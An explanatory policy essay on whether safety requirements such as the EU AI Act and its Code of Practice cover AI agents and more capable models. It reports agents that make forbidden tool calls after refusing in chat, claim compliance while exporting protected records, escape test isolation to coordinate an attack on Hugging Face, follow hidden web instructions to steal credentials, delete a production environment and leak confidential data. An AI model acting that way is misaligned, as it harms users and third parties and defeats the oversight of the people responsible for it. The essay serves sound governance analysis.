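# Can safety requirements written for today's language models bind agents and more capable AI?

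## What a safety requirement contains and how it can lapse

A safety requirement for artificial intelligence is a rule that sets what an AI developer or an AI system must do or achieve to count as safe enough. These rules appear in laws, technical standards, codes of practice and companies' own policies. Many were developed when the typical AI product was a chatbot that answered one prompt at a time using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The most prominent example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, before AI agents came into wide use, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Companies now put language models inside software that browses the web, runs commands and works for long stretches with little supervision, and they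 release stronger models within months. A requirement can remain in force through these changes but no longer protect anyone.

### From one answer to a group of agents

Suppose an administrator at a small company wants to know whether its web server has a known security hole. In the simplest case, the administrator types the server's software version into a chat window, and the model returns a paragraph on the flaws that researchers have published for that version. The administrator then decides what to do. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the numbers set during training) together with the architecture that arranges them. It defines a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for input and output, so even this chatbot is a system.

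Now suppose a software firm wraps the model in a scaffold of prompts, tools, a memory, and a control loop that feeds each result back to the model and calls for the next step. The administrator types "check our server and fix what you find". The model sends a command to a network scanner, reads the output, looks up a flaw, tries to exploit it, changes a setting and scans again. The model and scaffold together make an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps with limited human supervision. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) list five traits that distinguish an agent: it plans, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results.

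The model picks each of those steps as it goes, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can take different paths, and how risky a step is depends on the steps before it, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains. Scanning the company's own server is harmless, but the same scan is risky if the agent has just followed a link to another firm's server. Outsiders can also steer an agent, for example by planting instructions in a web page that it reads. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that such an attack on a chatbot may produce misleading text, while on an agent it can cause unauthorised code to run.

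In a larger firm, several agents might share the job. One maps the network, another writes a short program to exploit each flaw, a third runs the program, and a fourth writes the report. This is a multi-component system, meaning one built from several models, agents, tools or data sources that act on one another's outputs. The agent that writes the program may receive only a request for forty lines of code, with no indication of whose server the code will run against.

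### Legal force and practical force

A requirement can still "bind" in these settings in two senses, and either can hold without the other. It has legal force if it applies to the case and someone can enforce it. It has practical force if obeying it still gives the protection its drafters wanted.

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. The authority's order was legally binding, but Sun and colleagues observe that it applied to the service, so the disputed data may have remained in the model.

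The AI Act contains an example of the reverse case. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this robustness duty the part of the article that comes closest to addressing unreliable agents, though they doubt that developers can easily fulfil it. A developer that fulfilled it today would benefit its users, but no authority can demand it yet because EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. For agents in general, Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's main problem is "regulatory fit" rather than "regulatory scope", which in the terms used here means that its legal force is mostly secure but its practical force is in doubt.

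### Five parts, and how each can fail

The running example is an invented requirement: "the model refuses requests to help break into computer systems in at least 99% of test prompts". It resembles what companies measure when they test chatbots. A complete requirement of this kind has five parts, and this one is missing two.

| Part | What it settles | In the invented requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Thing regulated | What the rule is about | The model |
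| Trigger | When the rule applies | Missing; a drafter might add an amount of training compute |
| Measure of safety | Which quantity stands for safety | The share of requests refused, at least 99% |
| Test | How someone obtains that quantity | A set of prompts |
| Responsible party | Who must comply | Missing; presumably the company that trained the model |

Making the model the thing regulated causes problems once the model is used for more than chat. In the server example, the parameters stay the same, but only the agent and the group of agents can access a server. The risk now lies in the tools, permissions and surroundings. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports a growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model. Some protections still work better inside the model, however. Gardhouse and colleagues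 give the example of preventing it from reproducing sensitive training data, which one developer can do once and more reliably than every firm that builds an agent on top of the model.

A trigger's failure is harder to notice. One common trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which works as long as the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute. That link has weakened. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 would have missed those models. The AI Act's threshold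 is ten times lower and may well still cover them, but if algorithms keep improving, increasingly capable models will fall below any fixed threshold.

The best evidence of how a safety requirement can lapse concerns its measure. Refusal rate was a sensible stand-in for safety when a model could do harm only by writing something harmful. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it still works once a model has tools. The study used 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three, which gave a model the same request in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus extra pressure to comply. The requests came from finance, healthcare, education and law, and a program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as going ahead without a required authorisation. Across five open models, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat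 led to a forbidden call when it had tools and no extra pressure. The 10% figure was for Command R, and it was low mostly because that model rarely used its tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the mismatch within single runs. Across 17,420 runs, they tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one run, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while calling tools to query and export the protected records. Even when the instructions told the models to check first that an action was authorised, 219 such cases remained. That is a small share of the runs, but a test that checks only the text would count each case as a success.

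It is less certain how much of this carries over to the invented requirement. None of Gupta and colleagues' five models refused more than 76% of harmful requests in chat, so none would have met a 99% rule, and the study can't show how a model that did meet it would act. The prompts for the tool settings also named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), however, reports a small pilot in which training on 80 harmful requests with written refusals also reduced harmful tool calls in some small open models, though in one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, it also reduced legitimate tool use. A refusal rate therefore probably tracks harm in some models but not in others, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

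Some harms also begin without a harmful request. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes how more than a thousand agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and how hundreds of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for these tests, so the episode is poor evidence of how its public products behave. But a refusal rate of 99% or even 100% would not have captured this kind of harm, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and they therefore had no request to refuse.

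Tests can also stop matching how a system is used. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, the great majority of which examine only text. Even a test with tools and real tasks can mislead. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's offices, where it lost money. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better there. The same system then went to the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The agent had the same job in both places, but the people around it differed, as did how hard they tried to get things out of it. A set of test prompts fixed in advance differs from actual use much more than Anthropic's offices differed from a newsroom.

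The last part of a safety requirement is the party responsible. Suppose that in the server example one firm trained the model, another built the agent, a third supplied the network scanner, and the small company ran the system. If the agent breaks into a stranger's server, each of them can blame another. The firm that trained the model couldn't foresee every tool that others would attach to it. The firm that built the agent relied on assurances about a model it can't inspect closely. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a many-hands problem and note that toolmakers often fall outside the AI Act's main categories. Courts have begun to resolve simpler cases. In a Chinese case about the companion app AlienChat, which Sun and colleagues discuss, the court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. It did not fault the underlying model, because components the developers had added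 had drawn the material out. With an agent, it will often be harder to identify which component caused the harm.

### How the EU AI Act divides models from systems

The AI Act divides shared responsibility by setting separate rules for models and for systems. The rules for models apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act treats the most capable of these models as posing "systemic risk", and their providers must also assess and reduce that risk, with a voluntary Code of Practice as a guide. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its autonomy or use of tools. The rules for systems apply to the system's provider and, separately, to its deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. They include bans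 on certain practices, transparency duties, and the postponed requirements for high-risk systems, which cover safety components of regulated products and eight listed areas of use, including education and the administration of justice. The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as a system, so both sets of rules can apply to it, though the Commission calls its thinking preliminary. An agent built on another firm's model therefore involves what Nannini and colleagues call two regulated objects, often with a different company responsible for each.

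### Five views and three questions

Proposals for making requirements last differ mostly in which of the five parts they would repair. Some people argue that broad rules already cover agents and that regulators mainly need to interpret them. Others argue that agents need their own requirements, written for the system and its actions. A third proposal would change the trigger, so that duties depend on measured capability instead of compute or product type. A fourth would replace the fixed test with a requirement that developers argue, with evidence, that their systems are safe. The most restrictive proposal is that some systems should not be built until someone can show that they are safe.

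They disagree on three questions. The first is whether safety that a developer has tested in a model carries over to agents and groups of agents. The second is how anyone can test a requirement against agents, and against models stronger than those it was written for. The third is who updates the requirements, and what happens when a company breaks them.

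## The view that broad rules already cover agents

Some regulators think they need few new rules for agents because their existing rules apply regardless of what kind of software a company sells. The European Commission takes this view of the AI Act, and four UK regulators take a similar view of the laws they enforce.

### Definitions that name no architecture

The European Commission considers the AI Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "sufficient to cover AI agents" because both are broad. The Act defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that runs with some autonomy and works out from its input how to produce content, decisions or other outputs that can affect the physical or digital world. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many kinds of product. Neither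 definition mentions chat or language, and the second mentions a training method only as an example. An agent that scans servers and changes their settings fits the first definition, and the model inside it will usually fit the second.

The Commission also says that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently and that the line between agents and other AI is still moving. That is a fair reason not to add a third definition. A statute that defined agents would have to fix that line, and companies could then design or describe their products to fall just outside it.

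Under this reading, several of the Act's existing duties cover agents. The Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and the Commission notes that a company may have to build safeguards into an agent to comply. Since August 2026, the Act's transparency duties have also applied to agents that interact with people or generate content.

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, all four agreed in March 2026 that most AI agents fall within existing UK frameworks. In October, Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is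 not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Neely, *AI agents*, 2026). On 30 October the four regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act on behalf of individual people.

Finance shows the strength of this approach most clearly. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that a technology company could come under financial regulation once its product can arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers. Because the trigger is the activity, regardless of how much compute went into the model or how many agents share the work, it should outlast several generations of models.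 The CMA's guidance similarly applies consumer law to an agent that deals with customers just as it applies to a human who does, according to *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) by the law firm Cripps.

This view is weak because broad rules cover agents only within some regulator's remit. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, points out that the four regulators concentrate on harm to consumers, and that nobody senior in the UK government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. An agent that fills in a benefits claim wrongly could do as much damage as one that picks the wrong loan.

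The regulators' statements also do more to establish that the law applies to agents than to show that companies can comply with it in practice. In the same announcement as Nevinson's remark, the ICO acknowledged that the way developers currently train large models makes it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law. It said it was discussing this problem with the government, and it opened a six-week call for evidence on agents that will feed into guidance and a statutory code.

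### How the Code of Practice allows for change

The Commission points to the Code of Practice as the document that puts the Act into practice. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about how providers should assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission released it in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code gain a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

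The European Commission describes the Code as written to be "as future-proof as possible". The chapter on safety and security, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, shows how the drafters tried to achieve this. Most of their methods replace a fixed term with one whose content changes as the technology does. Each method protects at least one of the five parts of a requirement but leaves companies less certain of what they have to do.

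The chapter's glossary defines "model" broadly. One model can have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools", and a company that assesses a risk must generally consider all the versions that contribute to it. Those include the most advanced versions, the widely used ones, and advanced ones with few or no safeguards. In the server example, the developer couldn't test the chat version and ignore the one that can run a network scanner. The drawback is that a model may have dozens of versions, and the glossary specifies only that the relevant ones count "as the context requires".

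A recital on interpretation supports this wide reading. Companies that sign the Code agree to interpret every commitment in light of its objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The recital describes this "purposive interpretation" as particularly important because AI develops so quickly. It can protect any of the five parts, since it allows a regulator to reject a reading that fits the words but defeats their purpose. However, a company may not learn the correct reading until someone has worked it out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) works it out for a single commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It examines the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding law and the purpose, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist. Although that commitment is one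 of the more concrete in the chapter, the report came out more than fifteen months after the Code.

Under the Code, companies must evaluate their models with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond the best practice that providers already accept. If researchers find a better way to test whether an agent will break into a stranger's server, companies must adopt it or something as good, even if the Code isn't amended. A set of chat prompts may have met this standard when few other tests existed, but it is hard to see how it could now, at least for a model that companies sell for use in agents.

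The drawback is that no one can look up what the state of the art is on a given day. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers' own criteria still partly determine what compliance and safety mean, and that regulators can't easily compare those criteria. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena wants a public taxonomy to make those choices visible. The chapter partly answers this by requiring companies to record their key decisions and why they chose a particular method. They must show that record to the Commission's AI Office on request, but the public doesn't see it.

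The moving standard is also weaker for safeguards than for tests. Safety mitigations need only be "appropriate", and under the glossary a company can meet that requirement with ordinary best practice if that is enough for the purpose. An opening recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art, but a company could still argue that its case is an exception.

A more specific rule in Appendix 3.2 deals directly with agents. When a company tests a model, it must try to draw out the model's full abilities (elicitation) under conditions that match the expected context of use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. It must base those expectations on the products it plans or is considering, and on how others already use similar models, if it knows of such uses and can't exclude them for its own model. It must also match the elicitation abilities of people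 who might misuse the model. These requirements would fix much of the mismatch between chat and tool use that Gupta and colleagues measured. It remains uncertain how much a company has to anticipate. The developer in the server example would surely expect someone to attach a network scanner to a model that writes code well, but might not expect a customer to connect four agents and let one of them write exploits for another.

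Under Measure 4.1, a company defines tiers of risk for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter sets no pass mark such as 99%, but the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. For cyberattacks, the first tier might be the ability to find known flaws, and the second the ability to break into a well-defended network without help. If a model has reached only the first tier, the company must describe in advance what safeguards it would need if the model reached the second.

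Companies must also leave a safety margin that allows for abilities the model gains after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything it can do, and safeguards that someone might get around. This is probably the drafters' most direct attempt to cover systems more capable than existing ones. But the margin need only be "appropriate", and CSET observes that providers decide for themselves what level of risk to accept. CSET sees some protection in the requirement to decide beforehand, because providers then can't easily relax their standard when a release is due. That protection is limited, since companies may also update the document that contains their tiers, provided they record what they changed and why.

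Before releasing a model, a company writes a report for the AI Office on why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For the server agent, one such condition might be that customers have begun to let it install new tools without approval. Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if one of those conditions occurs or if it has other reasonable grounds to think the justification has been materially undermined. Examples of such grounds include new tools, more inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it runs), new integrations into AI systems, serious incidents, and developments that cast doubt on whether test results hold in the real world.

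This is a much better trigger for agents than training compute, because it can catch a model whose parameters haven't changed. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the altered version. It is less clear what counts as "materially" and how the rule applies to changes that other firms make. A developer may not know what a customer has built, and its duty to update starts only when it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. Measure 7.2 also gives companies an incentive to list few conditions, because each one could require them to redo their work.

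Measure 1.3 requires the company to review its whole framework for managing these risks at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. Each review must consider how the company expects to develop its models, and how it expects people to use them, over the following 12 months. This helps keep the measure of safety and the test from going out of date between formal revisions of the Code. It also makes compliance depend on a forecast, and developments in this field are hard to predict a year ahead.

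### The running example, rewritten

Using these techniques, a drafter could rewrite the invented requirement on refusals roughly as follows: "The provider keeps the risk that its model breaks into computer systems without authorisation at an acceptable level, in every version and with the tools it can reasonably expect the model to have." The measures above would supply the rest.

| Part | Original | Rewritten in the manner of the Code |
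|---|---|---|
| Thing regulated | The model | All relevant versions of the model, including those with tools |
| Trigger | Missing | Systemic-risk status, then release, then any material change in tools, inference compute or integrations |
| Measure of safety | At least 99% of requests refused | Acceptable risk of unauthorised intrusion, judged against tiers set in advance, with a safety margin |
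| Test | A set of prompts | At least state-of-the-art tests with the scaffolds and tools the provider expects |
| Responsible party | Missing | The provider of the model |

The rewritten version improves on the original by covering intrusions whether or not anyone asked for them. It would therefore apply to an agent that follows a link from the company's server to a stranger's and keeps scanning.

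The rewritten requirement is harder to check because it has no number. Anyone with the prompts could test whether a model refuses 99% of them, but two careful providers could apply the rewritten requirement to the same model and disagree about whether the risk was acceptable, and an outsider would struggle to say which was right. Something like this already happens with biological risks. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, reports that the existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion, and that their evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that evaluations have concentrated on ordinary public release and covered other settings less consistently, such as special access for trusted users. Providers had a duty to consider the context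 of use, but they didn't all consider the same contexts.

### When a new model counts as no riskier than an old one

One provision in the chapter relaxes the requirements by letting a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The company is then free of some duties for that model, such as having independent outsiders evaluate it for that risk. If the model passes the comparison for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly reports otherwise required for its most capable models.

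For the comparison to hold, the company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The two models must also have no known difference in capabilities, propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) or safeguards that could foreseeably and materially raise the risk. The company has to allow a wide enough margin for measurement error and missing information.

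This is sensible for a cheaper, weaker version of a model that has already gone through a full assessment, but it could mislead when the new model will work as an agent. The condition on known differences lists capabilities, propensities and safeguards, but omits what the chapter elsewhere calls affordances, such as access to tools and freedom from human oversight. Suppose a developer releases a model with the same benchmark scores as its predecessor, but gives it a command line and permission to act overnight. The two models look alike on the listed items. A strict regulator could still object that the new permissions create a different risk scenario, or that there are "other reasonable grounds" to think the risk has grown, and the text supports both objections. But the developer makes the initial comparison, and it is most likely to check the listed items.

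The choice of reference model is a second weak point. A model can serve as a reference if it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, even if it never went through the full assessment. The company must also know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. But if people used the reference model mainly for chat, its lack of known problems is weak evidence of how a similar model will act with tools. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or meet the full requirements. By then, customers may have built many agents on the model that was approved by comparison with it.

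The most advanced models probably won't qualify, because they score well above 2025 models. The provision matters more for small, cheap models, which appeal to firms that want to run many agents at once.

### Where broad wording runs out

The largest limit is that the chapter, according to its recitals, applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Those providers have to consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it, and must also monitor the model in any of their own products that run on it. But a firm that builds an agent on someone else's model has no duties under the chapter, so the rewritten requirement doesn't bind it. In the server example, that firm knows the agent best, because it chooses the tools, writes the instructions and decides which steps need a human's approval. It falls under the Act's rules for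 systems, but a tool that maintains a small company's server probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the most demanding of those rules wouldn't apply.

The Code's treatment of groups of agents shows another limit of broad rules. The chapter lists "colluding" with other AI systems, poor coordination and conflict among the tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk, so a company can't claim that the subject is outside the Code. But the chapter's guidance on mitigation is little more than one item in a list of examples, which suggests techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents" such as identifying models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. A company may choose other mitigations instead. It isn't clear that the suggested techniques would have been enough in the Hugging Face incident. The agents there used a channel of their own, and an approved protocol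 restrains only the agents that follow it. Incident monitoring might have caught them earlier.

A "state of the art" method can still be poor, because the phrase ranks methods against one another and doesn't require that any of them work. If nobody knows how to predict what a thousand interacting agents will do, a company can use the best test in existence and still learn very little. The drafters partly foresaw this problem. Companies may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, the safety margin must reflect uncertainty in the assessment, and a recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. Read together and strictly, these provisions imply that a company with no adequate test should hold the model back or restrict it. But the company makes the determination, and one with a product to launch is unlikely to choose that reading.

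Even the claim that the definitions cover agents has been questioned. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. One reason for doubt is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Companies that sign the Code also accept duties during development, but the Commission has said that the Code can't go beyond the scope of the Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act did require OpenAI to report this incident but may not require companies to report future ones. If so, the Act clearly binds agents on the market, but less clearly those in the laboratory,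 where the most capable agents appear first.

### The Commission's reply

The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary and doesn't claim that the existing texts settle everything. It says that the AI Office is following developments closely and will consider strategies for the risks that agents pose if the need arises. It has also invited bids for technical work on AI safety, including a part of the contract for evaluating the safety and security of agents. That work could supply some of the methods that the "state of the art" currently lacks.

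It also expects to revise the Code. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, which means by the summer of 2027, and can clarify broad terms through guidance in the meantime. Examples include the checklist on internal responsibility and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a workshop about what makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent. In a statement published with the Code, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended a mechanism that would also permit emergency updates in rare cases. They also worried that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development. In a sign of progress on that point, the Office presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum in November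 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

This reply is reasonable where the problem is a vague term, because guidance can make it precise without new legislation. It is less convincing for a firm that builds an agent on another company's model. Guidance on the chapter can set higher expectations for the model's provider, but it can't give duties to a firm the chapter doesn't cover. Gardhouse and colleagues find five gaps in how the Act's rules apply to agents.

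## The view that agents need requirements of their own

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the AI Act covers most agents, but they argue that its drafters tacitly assumed three things. These are that a company can draw a boundary around an AI system when it goes on sale, that the system's risks then stay fairly stable, and that each firm involved has a clear role. An agent that gains new tools, remembers past jobs and hands work to other agents makes all three assumptions less reliable. Gardhouse and colleagues test the Act on a favourable case, an agent that counts as high-risk and runs on a model with systemic risk, so the strictest duties for both systems and models apply. The gaps they find therefore remain even where the Act is strictest. Far fewer of the Act's protections would apply to the agent in the server example.

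### Five assumptions that fail

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which assumes that someone can say which outputs are correct. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. The Act also requires consistency, but engineers usually measure that as variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so it has the same problems. Robustness works better because it doesn't need a fixed answer. However, the Act mostly treats it as resilience to technical faults, to be achieved through backup systems and fail-safe plans. Those don't help when every component works and the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. The objection to accuracy also applies to systems that aren't agents. A chatbot that drafts a letter has no single correct output either, and Gardhouse and colleagues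 note that other lawyers have made a similar criticism of the Act's treatment of AI systems in general.

On misuse, the Act treats an attack as targeting a particular point in a system. Article 15 lists attacks on training data, pre-trained components and inputs, but an attacker can misdirect an agent through a series of steps that each look harmless. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of Google's coding agent Antigravity, which followed hidden instructions on a website and stole a user's credentials and code. The Act may already cover this attack, because its list includes inputs designed to make a model err, which arguably include hidden instructions, and its wording leaves room for other attacks. A more serious gap, which Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, is that the Act's specific duties on malicious use fall on model providers,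 while firms that build agents have only general cybersecurity duties.

The EU AI Act's privacy rules assume that a company collects data at identifiable moments and for purposes it has already defined. Techniques such as replacing names with codes work on a finished dataset, but an assistant that books medical appointments collects data as it works. It may hold both the user's medical history, which the clinic needs, and their bank balance, which the clinic shouldn't see. In 2025 a startup's agent told an outsider confidential details of a possible acquisition and then sent an apology without approval. Checking the training data would not have caught the disclosure, because the agent had found the information while doing its job. The EU's general data protection law still applies to personal data that an agent mishandles, so the gap is in the support that the Act was supposed to add.

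To prevent unfair decisions, the Act relies heavily on a fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must carry out before they use a high-risk system. This assumes that the system will keep making decisions in much the same way until the next assessment. The rule on bias rests on a similar assumption. It lets a provider use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to measure and correct bias, but the provider must then delete the data. An agent that runs a whole recruitment process and chooses its own tools for checking candidates could develop a bias after the deletion. But part of this gap has nothing to do with agents, because a private employer doesn't have to do the assessment for any kind of recruitment software. The Act addresses the worry that agents will mostly benefit people with money and technical skill mainly through non-binding provisions, and this gap, too, is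 partly unrelated to agents.

The oversight gap is the most specific to agents. Article 14 requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This requirement assumes that people can follow what the system is doing as it happens, and that a safe state exists. In December 2025, according to Gardhouse and Oueslati, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Pressing a stop button after the deletion wouldn't have restored the environment. An automatic kill switch has a different weakness, since someone must specify in advance which events should trigger it.

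Gardhouse and colleagues also found that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures and describe them to deployers, but doesn't clearly require deployers to implement them. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents need more than a human in the loop, and they examine three practices: auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time, and steering.

### Regulating objects, and too many hands

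Gardhouse and colleagues trace many of these gaps to what they call artefact-centric governance. The Act regulates models and systems as discrete objects, and its strictest duties depend on the use the provider intended for the object or the compute used to train it. If the small company in the server example gives its agent the password to a customer's network, the danger rises sharply, but the intended use and the training compute stay the same, so no new duty applies.

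California and New York recently passed laws that avoid this problem by making duties depend on the developer, so a large AI company has to comply whatever form its product takes. But these laws don't cover a small firm that builds a dangerous agent. Gardhouse and colleagues would focus instead on the tools, permissions and interfaces around an agent, and on the areas of law that already govern them, such as contract, tort and financial regulation. They leave the details to later work.

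Their many-hands problem makes the change harder. The Act expects the firms that build and use an agent to manage its risks with information from the model's provider, but that information may be too general or arrive too late. A provider can truthfully report that its model performs well on most tasks and add a vague caveat, from which the agent's builder learns little. A 2026 amendment helps only when a firm adapts someone else's AI system for a high-risk use, by requiring the original provider to supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. But the provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

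Companies that make tools for agents are mostly bound only by their contracts. Groups of agents are also a problem, because no single firm sees enough of their interactions to understand the risk. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest, as a start, that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already report under the Act. The suggestion is sensible but limited, because companies file much of this information before a product goes on sale.

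### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

The difficulty is the Act's rule on substantial modifications. A provider must assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and the system is allowed to adapt afterwards in ways the provider foresaw in that assessment. An unforeseen change is a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose, and the provider then needs a new assessment.

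An agent that screens job applicants might remember which candidates recruiters preferred and, after six months, rank people differently, even though nobody has edited its parameters or instructions. If the provider has records linking the new rankings to particular memories, it can work out whether its assessment allowed for the change. Without those records, the provider can't show that the assessment still describes the agent its customers are using, and it would struggle to show that the agent performs consistently throughout its life, as Article 15 requires.

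This conclusion applies only to drift that nobody can trace, so it doesn't rule out every agent that learns. A provider could freeze the agent's memory, log each change to it, or set limits in advance on how much the rankings may change. Providers also have time to develop such methods, because authorities can't enforce the high-risk duties before December 2027.

Nannini and colleagues think providers should begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Most agents have much the same architecture, so knowing how one was built is little help in working out which laws apply. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk and one that writes code usually isn't, even if the same model runs both.

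### Overseeing the layer that coordinates agents

When several agents share a job, an orchestration layer splits the work, chooses an agent for each part, keeps a shared memory, checks results and pauses for human approval. This coordinator is often a language model itself. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight needs to shift to this layer because interactions among agents create new risks of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. In the server example, the coordinator has information about which server an exploit is for, which the agent writing the exploit may lack. A coordinator can also spread one bad decision to every agent it directs.

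Hacker and Holweg consider whether the Act should have a new category for widely used "base agents", with rules similar to those for general-purpose models. One of their examples is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. Installing updates isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The agent might also run on a small model, trained with too little compute to count as posing systemic risk or even as general-purpose. The software around the model could then create a serious danger that neither the high-risk rules nor the general-purpose rules address. This argument has become stronger as better algorithms have let companies train capable models with less compute.

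Even so, they conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform. They argue that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose provider already has to assess that risk if the model is among the most capable, and that cybersecurity and liability law cover much of the rest. Their main proposal on oversight is therefore modest. In high-risk settings, a mandatory protocol would set how often people review an agent, what they examine and what they record. The protocol would apply to a coordinator only if it were part of a high-risk system.

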